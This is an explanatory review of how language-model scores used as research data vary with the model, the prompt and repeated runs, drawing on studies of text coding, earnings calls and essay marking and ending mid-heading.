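# How far language-model scores depend on the model, the prompt and the run, and what that means for policy

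## How a language model is used as a measuring instrument

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since 2023, researchers and public bodies have also used them to measure things. They send the model a text, such as a newspaper article, a job description or a reply to a government consultation, ask for a rating or category, and store the answer in a dataset. A score here means any rating, label or estimate that a model gives an item and that someone uses as data.

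Trained coders used to read the texts and apply a written guide by hand, which is slow and expensive. A model does the same job at a small fraction of the cost, but the same text can get a different score if the model is changed, the instruction is reworded, or the same model is run again.

### From a text to a number

In an invented example, a research funder has 2,000 short grant summaries and wants to know whether small institutions propose work of as much public benefit as large ones. One summary describes a plan to fit cheap air sensors in forty primary schools and test whether daily readings lead teachers to move outdoor play times. The funder wants a score from 1 to 5 for the public benefit of the work in each summary.

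The first step is to define the concept being measured. "Public benefit" could mean how many people a project reaches or how much it does for each of them. The sensor project would reach thousands of children but might do very little for any one child, so its score could depend on which meaning is used. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, call this step construct definition and separate it from observation, in which the model applies the settled definition to every item. A model can draft many plausible rubrics (the written definition, with the meaning of each score value), but each defines the concept slightly differently, so choosing a rubric means choosing what to measure. Dell and Rambachan think only theory and knowledge of the subject can guide that choice.

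When a rubric is vague, the model often scores something easy to detect, such as fluent prose. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had a model compare the same two business descriptions under different questions. Asking which was "better written" instead of which was more likely to succeed moved the answers by 12 to 13 percentage points. Some difference is desirable, since the questions measure different things. It is more worrying that "more likely to succeed" and "a better idea" produced almost identical answers, as if they were the same concept.

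The prompt is the full instruction that the model receives. It combines the rubric, the item, any role ("you are an experienced reviewer") and the permitted answers into one string, and everything in that string can affect the result. When Camuffo and colleagues added a line saying that Elon Musk or Peter Thiel backed a business, the answers shifted by about 13 points compared with naming an unknown backer. If a funder leaves the university's name in the summary, that name could shift the score in the same way.

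Then the funder picks a model, a version of it and its settings, and decides what form the answer should take. The form can change the answer. In another test by Camuffo and colleagues, the small model gpt-4o-mini almost always answered "No" to a yes-or-no question about whether one business was better, but leaned towards "Yes" when it rated the same proposition on a five-point scale. Software must also turn the reply into a number, and it may misread a reply like "4, though arguably 3".

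The funder now has a dataset of 2,000 scores and compares the averages for large and small institutions. The difference is the downstream estimate, a figure computed from the scores. Suppose the model adds half a point for polished writing, and 60% of summaries from large institutions are polished but only 20% of those from small ones. Large institutions will then score 0.2 points higher on average (0.5 × 0.4), even if the projects are equally good. Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on econometric work by Ludwig and others, point out that even a model with 95% accuracy can distort an estimate in this way if its errors are correlated with what is being studied.

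### Why the number moves

Suppose a model gives the sensor summary a 4. If a second model gives it a 3 under the same prompt, the difference is cross-model variance. If the funder keeps the model but rewords the request from "rate the public benefit" to "how much would the public benefit?", intending the same meaning, and the score changes, the difference is prompt variance. If the funder runs the original prompt again on the same model and gets a 3, the difference is sampling variance. Repeating the run a hundred times reveals only sampling variance. Even if the model returns a 4 every time, other models may all give different scores.

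Sampling variance comes from the way these models generate text. They work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a number z for every token it could produce next, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) ÷ Σ exp(z(u)/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens u, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user can sometimes choose. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. This randomness makes the text vary, which is useful in conversation but mostly a nuisance in measurement.

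If "4" and "3" are the only possible answers for the sensor summary and z is 0.5 higher for "4", the model answers "4" about 62% of the time at temperature 1, 92% at 0.2 and 56% at 2. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the answer with the higher z more often, but does not make that answer more likely to be correct.

At temperature zero the software skips the draw and takes the most likely token. A hosted model (one that runs on a company's servers) often still gives different answers to the same prompt, though it should give the same one every time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns in its software reference that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, traces the cause mainly to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the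 batch size affects the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order changes the rounding. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random.

Thinking Machines sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers made the computer do its additions in a fixed order, all 1,000 texts matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

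Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and every change occurred in the 4.3% of steps where the two highest values of z were less than 0.05 apart. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly reports that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change, while those in the middle do. A summary that is clearly a 5 will therefore keep its score, but the score of a borderline summary may change.

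This can happen at only one point in a one-digit answer. But many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that small rounding differences early on can lead to different chains of thought.

Many of these newer models do not offer temperature zero. The GPT-5 reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, as *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says the temperature must be 1 or left unset, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting one on Claude Haiku 5.5 can produce an error. A temperature setting can also have no effect without producing an error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting a graduate economics exam, reports sending GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 through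 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The setting had no effect, but the answer came back as normal, with no sign of this. Some published studies that report "temperature 0" may therefore not have run at that setting. Scores can also drift over the months because providers can change a hosted model.

### Reliability, validity and the statistics of agreement

Reliability is how closely repeated or alternative measurements of the same items agree. Validity is how well a score captures the concept it is meant to measure. A model that gives every polished summary a 4 on every run is highly reliable but a poor measure of public benefit. Low reliability limits validity, because scores that vary widely for the same item cannot closely reflect the concept, but high reliability alone is little evidence of validity.

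Validity is harder to check because nobody can observe "public benefit" directly. Dell and Rambachan return to an approach from 1950s psychology, in which researchers work out what the concept should and should not correlate with, then check whether the scores fit. The funder's scores should rise with the number of people a project would reach, and should not simply follow the length of the summary or the fame of the university.

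*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) defines two more terms, which apply to whole studies. A study is replicable if the same data, code and model give the same results again. It is robust if other reasonable models, versions or prompts give similar findings from the same data. (The paper uses "reproducibility" for tests of the same model on new data, though some fields swap "reproducibility" and "replicability".) A study can be replicable without being robust. For example, a funder that stores a model on its own computers can rerun the analysis for years and get nearly the same numbers, even if no other model supports the result.

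To put a figure on agreement, the simplest choice is percent agreement, the share of items on which two coders, human or machine, give the same answer. It flatters coders when one answer is very common. Suppose two coders each go through 200 summaries and flag those that promise a public benefit. Each flags 180, or 90%, and they agree on 170, or 85%. Two people flagging 90% of summaries at random would both flag 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both pass over 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa takes this luck out:

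kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The value of 0.17 is fair because, of the 20 summaries that one coder leaves unflagged, the other leaves only 5 unflagged. Kappa is also sensitive to small changes when one category dominates. If the coders agreed on six more summaries, with each still flagging 180, kappa would double to 0.33. Camuffo and colleagues found an extreme case in which two Google models agreed 75% of the time but had a kappa of exactly zero, because one of them had picked option A every time. Their test repeated a single pair of texts, so it is more useful for illustrating the formula than for measuring the models.

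F1 is the usual statistic when one set of answers serves as the standard. It combines precision (the share of the model's flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags) into one figure between 0 and 1, which is low if either is low. If one of the two coders above is the standard, the other has an F1 of 0.92 for flagged summaries and 0.25 for unflagged ones. Reporting only the 0.92 would be accurate but would hide the coders' poor agreement on unflagged summaries.

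Rank correlation compares two sets of scores using only the order of the items in each. It runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

### Ranking, levels and cut-offs

How much stability is enough depends on what the funder does with the scores. Here are invented ratings of five summaries by three models.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warning app | 5 | 4 | 4 |
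| Hospital rota software | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| School air sensors | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Soil survey | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Medieval coin catalogue | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Models A and B differ in their score for every summary but rank the summaries in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. A funder that only wants to read the most promising applications first could use either model. But if it reports the average score each year and switches from A to B between reports, it will announce a one-point fall in public benefit that is due only to the change of model.

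Model C has the same average as A, so the annual report would be unaffected. But C ranks the summaries quite differently (its rank correlation with A is about 0.53), and this becomes serious if the funder sends only summaries scoring 4 or more to its expert panel. Three of the five would reach the panel under either A or C, but A's three include the air sensors and C's include the soil survey instead. Under B, only the flood app would reach the panel.

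Random errors in a language model's scores largely cancel in an average over 2,000 summaries, but they can still decide the outcome for an applicant whose project is close to the cut-off. A constant bias towards high or low scores does not change a ranking, but it shifts every total and affects every decision based on a fixed cut-off. A single agreement figure is therefore not very informative unless it is reported together with what the scores will be used for.

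### How the practice spread

Long before 2023, researchers used computers to measure text by counting words from fixed lists or by training a program on texts that people had already coded by hand. The second method required a new round of hand coding for each new concept. Chat models removed that step because they could follow a rubric in ordinary language. Early experiments, which Camuffo and colleagues review, found that models matched or beat crowd workers and even expert coders on many tasks. These results explain why the practice took off, but they are outdated as evidence about today's models because newer systems have long since succeeded the ones tested.

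In January 2026, Camuffo and colleagues listed studies that had used language models to rate business plans, merger announcements, crowdfunding campaigns and founders' interviews. In August, Dell and Rambachan wrote that economists used to struggle to find any measure they could apply at scale, but now have to choose among many plausible ones that may support different conclusions.

Researchers hold four main views on whether to rely on the scores. Optimists think a good model codes as well as people do, so its scores can replace theirs. Others think that every score depends on the model that produced it, and that a finding from one model may not hold with another. A third group, including Dell and Rambachan, would use the scores after correcting them against a sample that people coded carefully. The fourth view is that researchers should combine scores from several models and repeated runs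 and report the result as a range. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera come closest to this view.

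## The view that a good model codes as well as people do

Optimists start from how much people disagree when they rate text. In an example from *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), five people rated the politeness of an online message that read "No, I didn't know that. Where does this 'rule' come from?" Their ratings ran from 12.5 to 71 out of 100. Researchers normally accept such disagreement and use the average. If a language model agrees with that average about as closely as a typical rater does, and costs a few cents, optimists see no reason to trust it less than a person. The paper makes the fullest case for this view and concludes that GPT, OpenAI's family of models, is "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators".

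Asirvatham and colleagues draw their evidence from GABRIEL, a free program that puts the same question to a GPT model for every text in a dataset and stores the answers. A user types an attribute such as "populist", adds a definition if necessary, and gets a rating from 0 to 100 for each text. They stress that pasting the texts into ChatGPT would give similar results more slowly, so their claim is about the models rather than the program. They want scores to be accurate, which means agreeing with human ratings or outside facts, and direct, which means coming from the text and not from the model's memory or a correlated clue.

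### Agreement with human coders

The study took its tasks from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, to avoid picking convenient examples. It started with about 317,000 text datasets and kept those with an open licence and a tag for human annotation. A GPT model then picked out those with complete human labels for whole texts. This left 338 usable datasets and 1,141 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper article is about sport. GPT-5 wrote the definitions, and nine OpenAI models labelled up to 200 texts per task. Here are the results for five of the models. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model gave the human label.

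| Model | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy | Middle half of tasks | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 65% | 64% | 53–78% | 0.56 |
| gpt-4o | 77% | 80% | 68–91% | 0.70 |
| gpt-5-nano | 78% | 82% | 69–92% | 0.71 |
| gpt-5-mini | 80% | 85% | 70–94% | 0.73 |
| gpt-5 | 81% | 85% | 71–95% | 0.75 |

This is impressive for models that nobody had trained or adjusted for any of the tasks, and accuracy was similar across subject areas. But in the worst tenth of tasks, even the best models were right about half the time or less, which is no better than a coin toss if the two answers are equally common. Careless human labels or the automatic definitions may explain some of those failures.

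The 1,141 tasks cannot show whether a person would have done better, because each text has a single agreed label. To make that comparison, Asirvatham and colleagues used data with several ratings per item, covering the formality of sentences, the politeness of online messages, and 21 measures from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate countries' institutions each year. They calculated the rank correlation between each person's ratings and the average of the other raters, then between the model's ratings and the human average.

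| Measure | Typical person | gpt-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Politeness | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| V-Dem (average of 21) | 0.57 | 0.71 |

If each V-Dem measure counts separately, gpt-5 beat the typical person on 13 of 23 measures, lost on 3 and was statistically level on 7. The phrase "indistinguishable from human evaluators" rests on these 23 comparisons, but 21 of them involved no text. The model received only a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and rated things like press freedom from what it had learned in training. V-Dem's ratings are public, so it may have learned those too. The paper's counterargument is that the much smaller gpt-5-mini does nearly as well (0.68) and has less room for memorised facts. But the even smaller gpt-5-nano drops to 0.38, although it is almost as accurate as gpt-5 on the Hugging Face texts. That suggests the V-Dem result depends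 heavily on stored knowledge, at least of history and perhaps of V-Dem's ratings, so it is weak evidence about how well a model codes a document.

The two remaining measures are formality, on which the model did worse than a single human coder, and politeness, on which it did better. But researchers usually average several coders, which partly cancels out individual quirks, so doing better than one coder is a limited win. Let r be the correlation between two individual raters. If five people rate each message and their errors are independent, one person's correlation with the average of the other four is 2r ÷ √(1 + 3r). If that correlation is 0.45, r is about 0.31. The averages of two separate groups of five would then correlate at 5r ÷ (1 + 4r), or about 0.7. So gpt-5's 0.52 is better than one coder but well below what a second group of five would achieve. Averaging five runs of the model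 would not close the gap if it makes the same mistakes each time.

Human labels can also be wrong, so the model may be right in some cases where it disagrees with people. In one test of 150 cases, GABRIEL picked the argument that had won a Reddit debate 68.5% of the time, compared with 60% for a human labeller. This is only suggestive, because the test was small and used one labeller. GABRIEL also used local web pages to rate how willing people in each US county are to borrow, and its ratings tracked county credit scores published after the model's training had ended.

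### Rewording the prompt

Asirvatham and colleagues rated 300 excerpts from State of the Union speeches on ten attributes, using their standard prompt and 100 rewritten versions. One version is 32 words long, another is 563 words of mock-Shakespearean English, and a third is in texting slang. The average correlation with the standard prompt ranged from 0.76 for "isolationist" to 0.98 for foreign policy focus. Short prompts did about as well as long ones. They also varied the attributes' definitions in the same way and compared the results with ratings based on the attribute's name alone. The correlation was at least 0.81 for nine attributes but only 0.64 for anger towards the other party, which rarely appears in the speeches.

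These figures support the claim that varying the prompt has little effect on how the texts are ranked, but a correlation cannot show whether the scores shifted up or down overall. The paper defends using correlation because most applications rely on the relative order of items. This is fair for many regressions, but not for fixed cut-offs or yearly averages.

All the versions were also sensible, neutral ways of asking the same thing. Asirvatham and colleagues accept that a leading prompt would bias a model, as it would bias human coders, and other studies have found larger effects from wording. Their experiment with 3,000 artificial social media posts shows how much a definition can matter. When they defined "pro environment" as support for clean energy only, posts about plants and landscapes averaged 5 out of 100. With no definition, the same posts averaged 50. The model followed the prompt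 in both cases, which is good news for careful users. But the result is in tension with their advice that a definition is not always necessary, because leaving it out lets the model determine which concept is measured.

### Text, memory and correlated clues

A model that had memorised the human labels should do better on datasets that were online before its training ended. GPT-5 matched the human label 81.4% of the time on 716 tasks from before its training cut-off and 80.6% on 425 tasks from after it. None of the eight models that allowed this comparison showed a statistically significant gap. It now looks unlikely that memorisation greatly improves scores on ordinary labelling tasks, although the authors acknowledge that some of the later datasets may have been online elsewhere before they reached Hugging Face.

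The other worry is that a model asked about environmentalism might respond to the speaker's left-wing politics instead. To test this, Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT write 1,000 campaign speeches for Labour politicians in the UK with no mention of the environment, then rated them with and without two added environmental paragraphs. The average "pro environment" rating was 93.5 with the paragraphs and 2.2 without them, while the "left wing" rating stayed above 93. They also cut the environmental passages from real reports about business rules in US counties. This reduced the rating for strict environmental regulation by 81% and changed a rating for local business taxes by less than 10%. Much of the remaining environmental rating came from passages that the cutting had missed.

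Another test used invented company earnings statements, dated late 2013, for 160 real firms, each with a random level of optimism. The model's ratings correlated with the optimism in the text but not with the firms' actual share returns in 2014.

Together these tests make it hard to argue that the models routinely guess from context when the text contains no evidence. Context could still affect the score of a borderline text, where a small clue may be enough to change it. A vague sentence about farm subsidies might score as greener if it came from a Labour politician than from a Conservative, and a test that removes all the environmental content would miss this. The famous backers in Camuffo and colleagues' test had this kind of effect.

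### What human coding costs

Asirvatham and colleagues estimate the cost of rating each text on ten attributes as follows.

| Texts | gpt-5-nano | gpt-5 | One human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 State of the Union speeches | $0.14 | $3.46 | about $2,600 |
| 100,000 full-length sermons | $43 | $1,083 | about $700,000 |

The human cost is based on a reading speed of 238 words a minute, two minutes per text to enter the ratings, pay of $15 an hour and a 20% platform fee. The model cost is based on only 250 tokens of output per text, which is low for a model that reasons before answering. Ten times as much output would still raise gpt-5's bill for the speeches only to about $9. No plausible change to the assumptions would close the gap between the two costs.

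This is the optimists' best argument, because for many projects the alternative to a model is no data at all. The same team used GABRIEL to sift 18 million Wikipedia article titles and build a dataset of about 37,000 technologies, with dates of invention and adoption and ratings for qualities such as bulk and ease of use. Nobody would have paid people to do that work. But cheap scores also make it easy to try hundreds of attributes and report only those that give a significant result. The team recognises this danger and recommends settling the attributes and definitions on half of the data and reporting results from the other half.

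In a real project the saving can be much smaller. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, spent $185 on model coding and more than $1,000 on research assistants. The $185 covered five runs of each of three models, or about $12 a run. The time saving was larger. The models finished in about 7.5 hours, while the assistants' 67 hours of work took more than five weeks.

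### A test on messages in economic experiments

Baranski and colleagues, a university team, provide the most useful outside check on the optimists' view. In many economic experiments, participants can write to each other, and coders then sort the messages, for example by whether they contain a promise. The team took messages from three published experiments on leadership, trust and bargaining. Three research assistants and three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat) coded each set again, and a majority vote decided the models' answer.

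They call model coding reliable only if it meets two conditions. First, the models must agree with the assistants at least as closely as two independent human codings agree with each other. The models met this condition, with an average kappa of 0.75 between models and assistants, compared with 0.68 between the assistants and the coders in the original studies.

The second condition is that the model's codes lead to the same conclusions about how messages affect behaviour. A model can meet the first condition without meeting this one. If two assistants each code 90% of messages correctly and make independent errors, they agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that imitates the first assistant and matches that person's codes 82% of the time meets the first condition, but it adds its own errors to the assistant's and is correct on only about 76% of messages (0.9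 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18). In simulations on these assumptions, the typical estimate of a true effect of 0.15 was 0.118 with the assistant's codes and 0.076 with the model's. The second condition failed in 36% of the simulated datasets that met the first.

The models also did well on the real messages when Baranski and colleagues reran 12 statistical tests from the original studies. The models' codes gave effects in the same direction as the assistants' codes in all 12 tests, and agreed with them on statistical significance in 10. The assistants' codes agreed with the original codes on significance in only 9. Replacing one group of human coders with another therefore changed the results at least as much as replacing people with models, which strongly supports the reply that people are an imperfect standard.

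The models failed seriously in one case, the bargaining experiment. Players wrote messages such as "50-50 me you?" to suggest that two of them share the money and leave the third with nothing. The human assistants found such proposals in 40% of conversations and the models in about 21%, and agreement between them was low, with a kappa of 0.46. Adding clear examples to the prompt did not help, and letting the models rewrite the instructions barely helped. Explaining the players' shorthand raised the models' share to 43% and kappa to 0.76.

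This is compatible with the finding that rewording matters little, because the better prompt supplied missing information. But the researchers found the problem by comparing the models with human coders. They calculate that human coding of a random 10% of the conversations would have exposed it 97% of the time, and they advise researchers to keep coding a subset by hand. (Baranski and Cooper had each co-written one of the original studies, so they were unusually well placed to spot what the models had missed.)

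### Other models and new tasks

Asirvatham and Mokski did the research for *GPT as a Measurement Tool* at OpenAI, which supported the work. OpenAI's Economic Research Team also released GABRIEL, as the company announced in *Scaling social science research*. The results include the poor scores of older GPT models, so the study is hardly a whitewash, but all nine models belong to OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. The study therefore cannot show how Claude, Gemini or an open model would do on the same tasks.

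On the experiment messages, runs of models from different developers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for pairs of assistants, which is somewhat reassuring. But models can also share mistakes. On the bargaining shorthand, a single model averaged a kappa of 0.43 with the assistants, and the vote of all three reached only 0.46. Baranski and colleagues also cite Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who found that models fell notably short of human agreement on most of 20 language tasks.

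The optimists and their critics differ most over what to do with a new task. In February 2026, Asirvatham and colleagues advised that checking a small sample by hand is useful but in many cases unnecessary, because a model that is accurate on so many tasks will probably be accurate on the next one. Three months later, Asirvatham and colleagues wrote in slides for a Stanford conference that "Validation remains necessary". The later advice fits their data better. A median accuracy of 85% is a good reason to try a model, but a researcher with a new concept cannot know in advance whether the model will code it as accurately as a typical task or as poorly as the worst tenth.

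Two models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. If each matches the human labels on 85% of texts in a yes-or-no task, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of the texts, if they mislabel the same ones, to 30%, if they mislabel entirely different ones.

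## The view that every score depends on the model that gave it

Some researchers think a score depends as much on the model as on the text. They argue that the choice of model shapes the data and that few studies give reasons for it, though they do not necessarily think people would code the text better. Camuffo and colleagues reported, from small tests on business descriptions, that changing the wording, context or model could move answers by 12 to 85 percentage points. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) then tested the effect of the choice of model alone, on a large scale, in *Same Text, Different Numbers*.

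The texts came from earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its latest results with financial analysts. They were the managers' answers to questions in 1,946 calls held by 501 large US firms in 2024, and averaged about 3,900 words. Seven models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored every text on thirteen measures. For each measure, all seven received the same prompt, with a definition, a scale and an instruction to use only the text. No task involved a forecast, so differences between the models' scores could not come from different predictions about the future.

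The models ran at temperature zero. Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that a low temperature reduces sampling variance but not differences between models.

### How far the seven models agreed

The average rank correlation was 0.52 across all pairs of models and all thirteen measures. The table shows eight of the measures, and its last three columns divide up the variance, the usual statistical measure of how widely scores are spread.

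| Measure | Mean rank correlation | Transcript | Provider | Provider-by-transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Innovation | 0.76 | 52.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 58.5% | 10.1% | 31.4% |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 45.4% |
| Political risk (five models) | 0.52 | 47.9% | 4.9% | 47.2% |
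| Integrity | 0.32 | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.52 | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% |

Sentiment is how positive the managers sound, and integrity is how much they stress ethics and openness. The specificity ratio is the number of names, dates, amounts and similar details divided by the number of words.

To get the shares, Boustanifar and Mansouri treat each score as a sum:

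score = overall average + transcript effect + provider effect + remainder

The transcript effect is how far a call's score, averaged across all the models, is above or below the overall average. The provider effect is how high or low a model scores on average across all calls. In the invented grant example, Model B scored every summary exactly one point below Model A, which is purely a provider effect. Model C had the same average as Model A but ranked the summaries differently, and such differences count toward the remainder, the provider-by-transcript share. Each model scored each call only once, so the remainder also includes any sampling variance that remained at temperature zero.

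The transcript share (34.4% on average) is the part that would remain if the model changed. The provider share (33.4%) is a constant bias, which doesn't affect how any one model ranks the transcripts but distorts comparisons between studies that used different models. Researchers can remove this bias by subtracting each model's average from its scores.

The provider-by-transcript share (32.2%) is harder to correct because it changes which companies look risky or honest, and adding or subtracting a constant from each provider's scores doesn't remove it. Without the provider share, the transcript share is 34.4 ÷ (34.4 + 32.2), or 52%, of what is left. This is consistent with the mean rank correlation of 0.52, which is also unaffected by how high or low a model's scores are overall.

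The nearly equal thirds are averages across very different measures. A researcher measuring sentiment can change models without much effect on how the calls rank. For uncertainty, the models rank the calls fairly similarly but differ greatly in the level of their scores. For integrity, they differ in both ranking and level.

The shares also depend on how much the texts differ. Managers of large companies probably sound much alike on integrity when they answer questions about quarterly profits, which leaves little difference for any model to detect. The same seven models would probably look more consistent on a mixture of ethics statements and sales brochures. This helps reconcile the results with those of Asirvatham and colleagues, whose GPT model easily distinguished speeches with environmental paragraphs from those without.

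### Different definitions, thresholds and arithmetic

On a call in November 2024, managers of the electronics retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk, citing the tariff discussion. Alibaba's model, Qwen, gave it 0.00, although its justification also mentioned tariffs. The other models' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.70. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that the models applied different implicit definitions of political risk.

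That is plausible, because neither model had missed the passage. But the prompt listed tariffs as an example of political risk, so Qwen may have failed to follow the rubric. If so, the practical advice would be to use a better model, since the definition was already clear on this point. The models' justifications can't show which explanation is right, because the prompt asked for the score first and each model wrote its justification afterwards.

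Models can also share a definition but differ in how much evidence it takes to raise the score. Anthropic's model and Qwen gave more than 99% of calls a political risk of 0.00, while the other five each scored between 12% and 42% of calls above zero. A researcher using either of those two would have had almost nothing to analyse. Boustanifar and Mansouri left both out of their political-risk results, so the 0.52 in the table is the agreement among the other five and overstates the agreement among all seven.

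The prompts were loose enough to allow such differences. The uncertainty prompt described only the ends of the scale, 0.00 for a very certain outlook and 1.00 for a very uncertain one, and left the interpretation of values such as 0.4 to each model. A more detailed scale might reduce the differences, but essay marking suggests that it would not eliminate them.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays against the official exam rubric, which has five criteria and a total of 1,000 points. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, yet every model's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that chose a model by its correlation would therefore miss this difference, which could decide whether a pupil passed if there were a pass mark. On a second set of essays, in English, the models varied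 in harshness 8 to 15 times as much as trained human markers did. The level of the marks also shifted, by up to 133 points, in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company.

Thresholds also differ among much stronger models. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to rate social media comments for hate speech, and some models called comments hateful more readily than others. But a scale built from all nine models' answers ranked the comments much as a scale built from human answers did, with a correlation of 0.916. This is encouraging for rankings, although combining the models hides some of the differences between them. In a wider set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to need more evidence before calling a comment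 hateful (a correlation of 0.52), so thresholds may shift as models improve instead of converging.

The specificity ratio had the lowest agreement of all thirteen measures, although it was meant to be the easy case. The models had to count seven kinds of detail listed in the prompt, such as people, places and dates, and divide the count by the number of words.

Part of the trouble was in the count of details, where the typical figure per call ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The word totals were worse, with some models giving about a tenth of the true figure and OpenAI's giving more than double. Totals from different models were almost unrelated (a mean rank correlation of 0.12). DeepSeek's answers described dividing the number of characters by 4.5, which would give a reasonable estimate if the number of characters were right, but its totals were among those ten times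 too low.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) reports large errors when models state a text's length directly. *TASE* (2025) tests how well models handle the units of a text. Their average counting accuracy fell from above 60% for sentences under 10 words to below 20% for sentences over 75 words. The earnings-call texts were about fifty times as long as a 75-word sentence.

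When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced the models' word totals with the true counts, which any word processor can produce, the mean rank correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The wrong totals therefore accounted for nearly a third of the gap between 0.23 and perfect agreement (0.24 out of 0.77). The new correlation was still below the average for the thirteen measures because the models also disagreed about what to count.

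### Whether the models' confidence helps

If a model's stated confidence showed which of its scores were reliable, researchers could keep the confident scores and check the rest. Each prompt therefore asked for a confidence level between 0 and 1. About 30% of all scores had a confidence of exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths had a confidence between 0.70 and 0.95. For calls on which both models in a pair reported at least their usual confidence, the mean correlation was 0.48, slightly lower than the 0.52 for all calls.

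With the strictest definition of high confidence, the correlation fell to 0.33, but that figure covers only six measures. For climate and political risk, the models were most confident when they gave a score of zero, so the confident scores varied too little for a meaningful correlation. There is good evidence that the models' stated confidence does not identify dependable scores, but weaker evidence that confident scores are worse.

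The models' different training cutoff dates do not explain the disagreement either. Training data from 2025 might include news about a 2024 call, and that news might influence the score. But pairs of models with similar cutoff dates agreed no more than pairs whose dates were far apart.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also looked for features of the calls that might predict when models disagree. Disagreement was higher for calls with more talk about the future, but not for calls with prose that was harder to read. All the features they tried, together with the measure, the industry and the quarter, explained only about 20% of the variation in disagreement. A researcher therefore cannot easily predict which scores would change with another model and has to run one to find out.

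### What happened to the regression results

Finance researchers usually want such scores to help explain something else. Boustanifar and Mansouri therefore ran the same regression with each language model's scores on each measure, one set at a time. They used each set to explain how a company's share price moved on the day of the call and the next trading day, relative to what a standard model of returns would predict.

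A sentiment score one standard deviation higher (a typical step up in that model's scores) went with an extra return of 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and all seven results were statistically significant. More uncertainty was associated with lower returns for all seven models. The estimated effect was between −0.4 and −0.6 points for six of them and −1.1 for Anthropic's. For each measure, a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the effect was the same across all seven models.

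For climate risk, the estimates ran from −0.4 to +0.2, and only Qwen's −0.4 was significant. For management clarity, only Meta's model gave a significant result. For the specificity ratio, only two of the seven models did, Mistral's and OpenAI's. Someone who used only one model could therefore have reported an effect that the other models' results would not support.

Boustanifar and Mansouri go a little further, concluding that three researchers with different models could report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same concept. The signs of the estimates do vary this way, but no measure had a significant positive result with one model and a significant negative one with another. With 89 regressions in all, a stray result like Qwen's could also be due to chance. Their evidence shows that the choice of model can create or remove a finding and change its size, but it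 includes no case of a significant finding being reversed.

### Low-cost models and vague concepts

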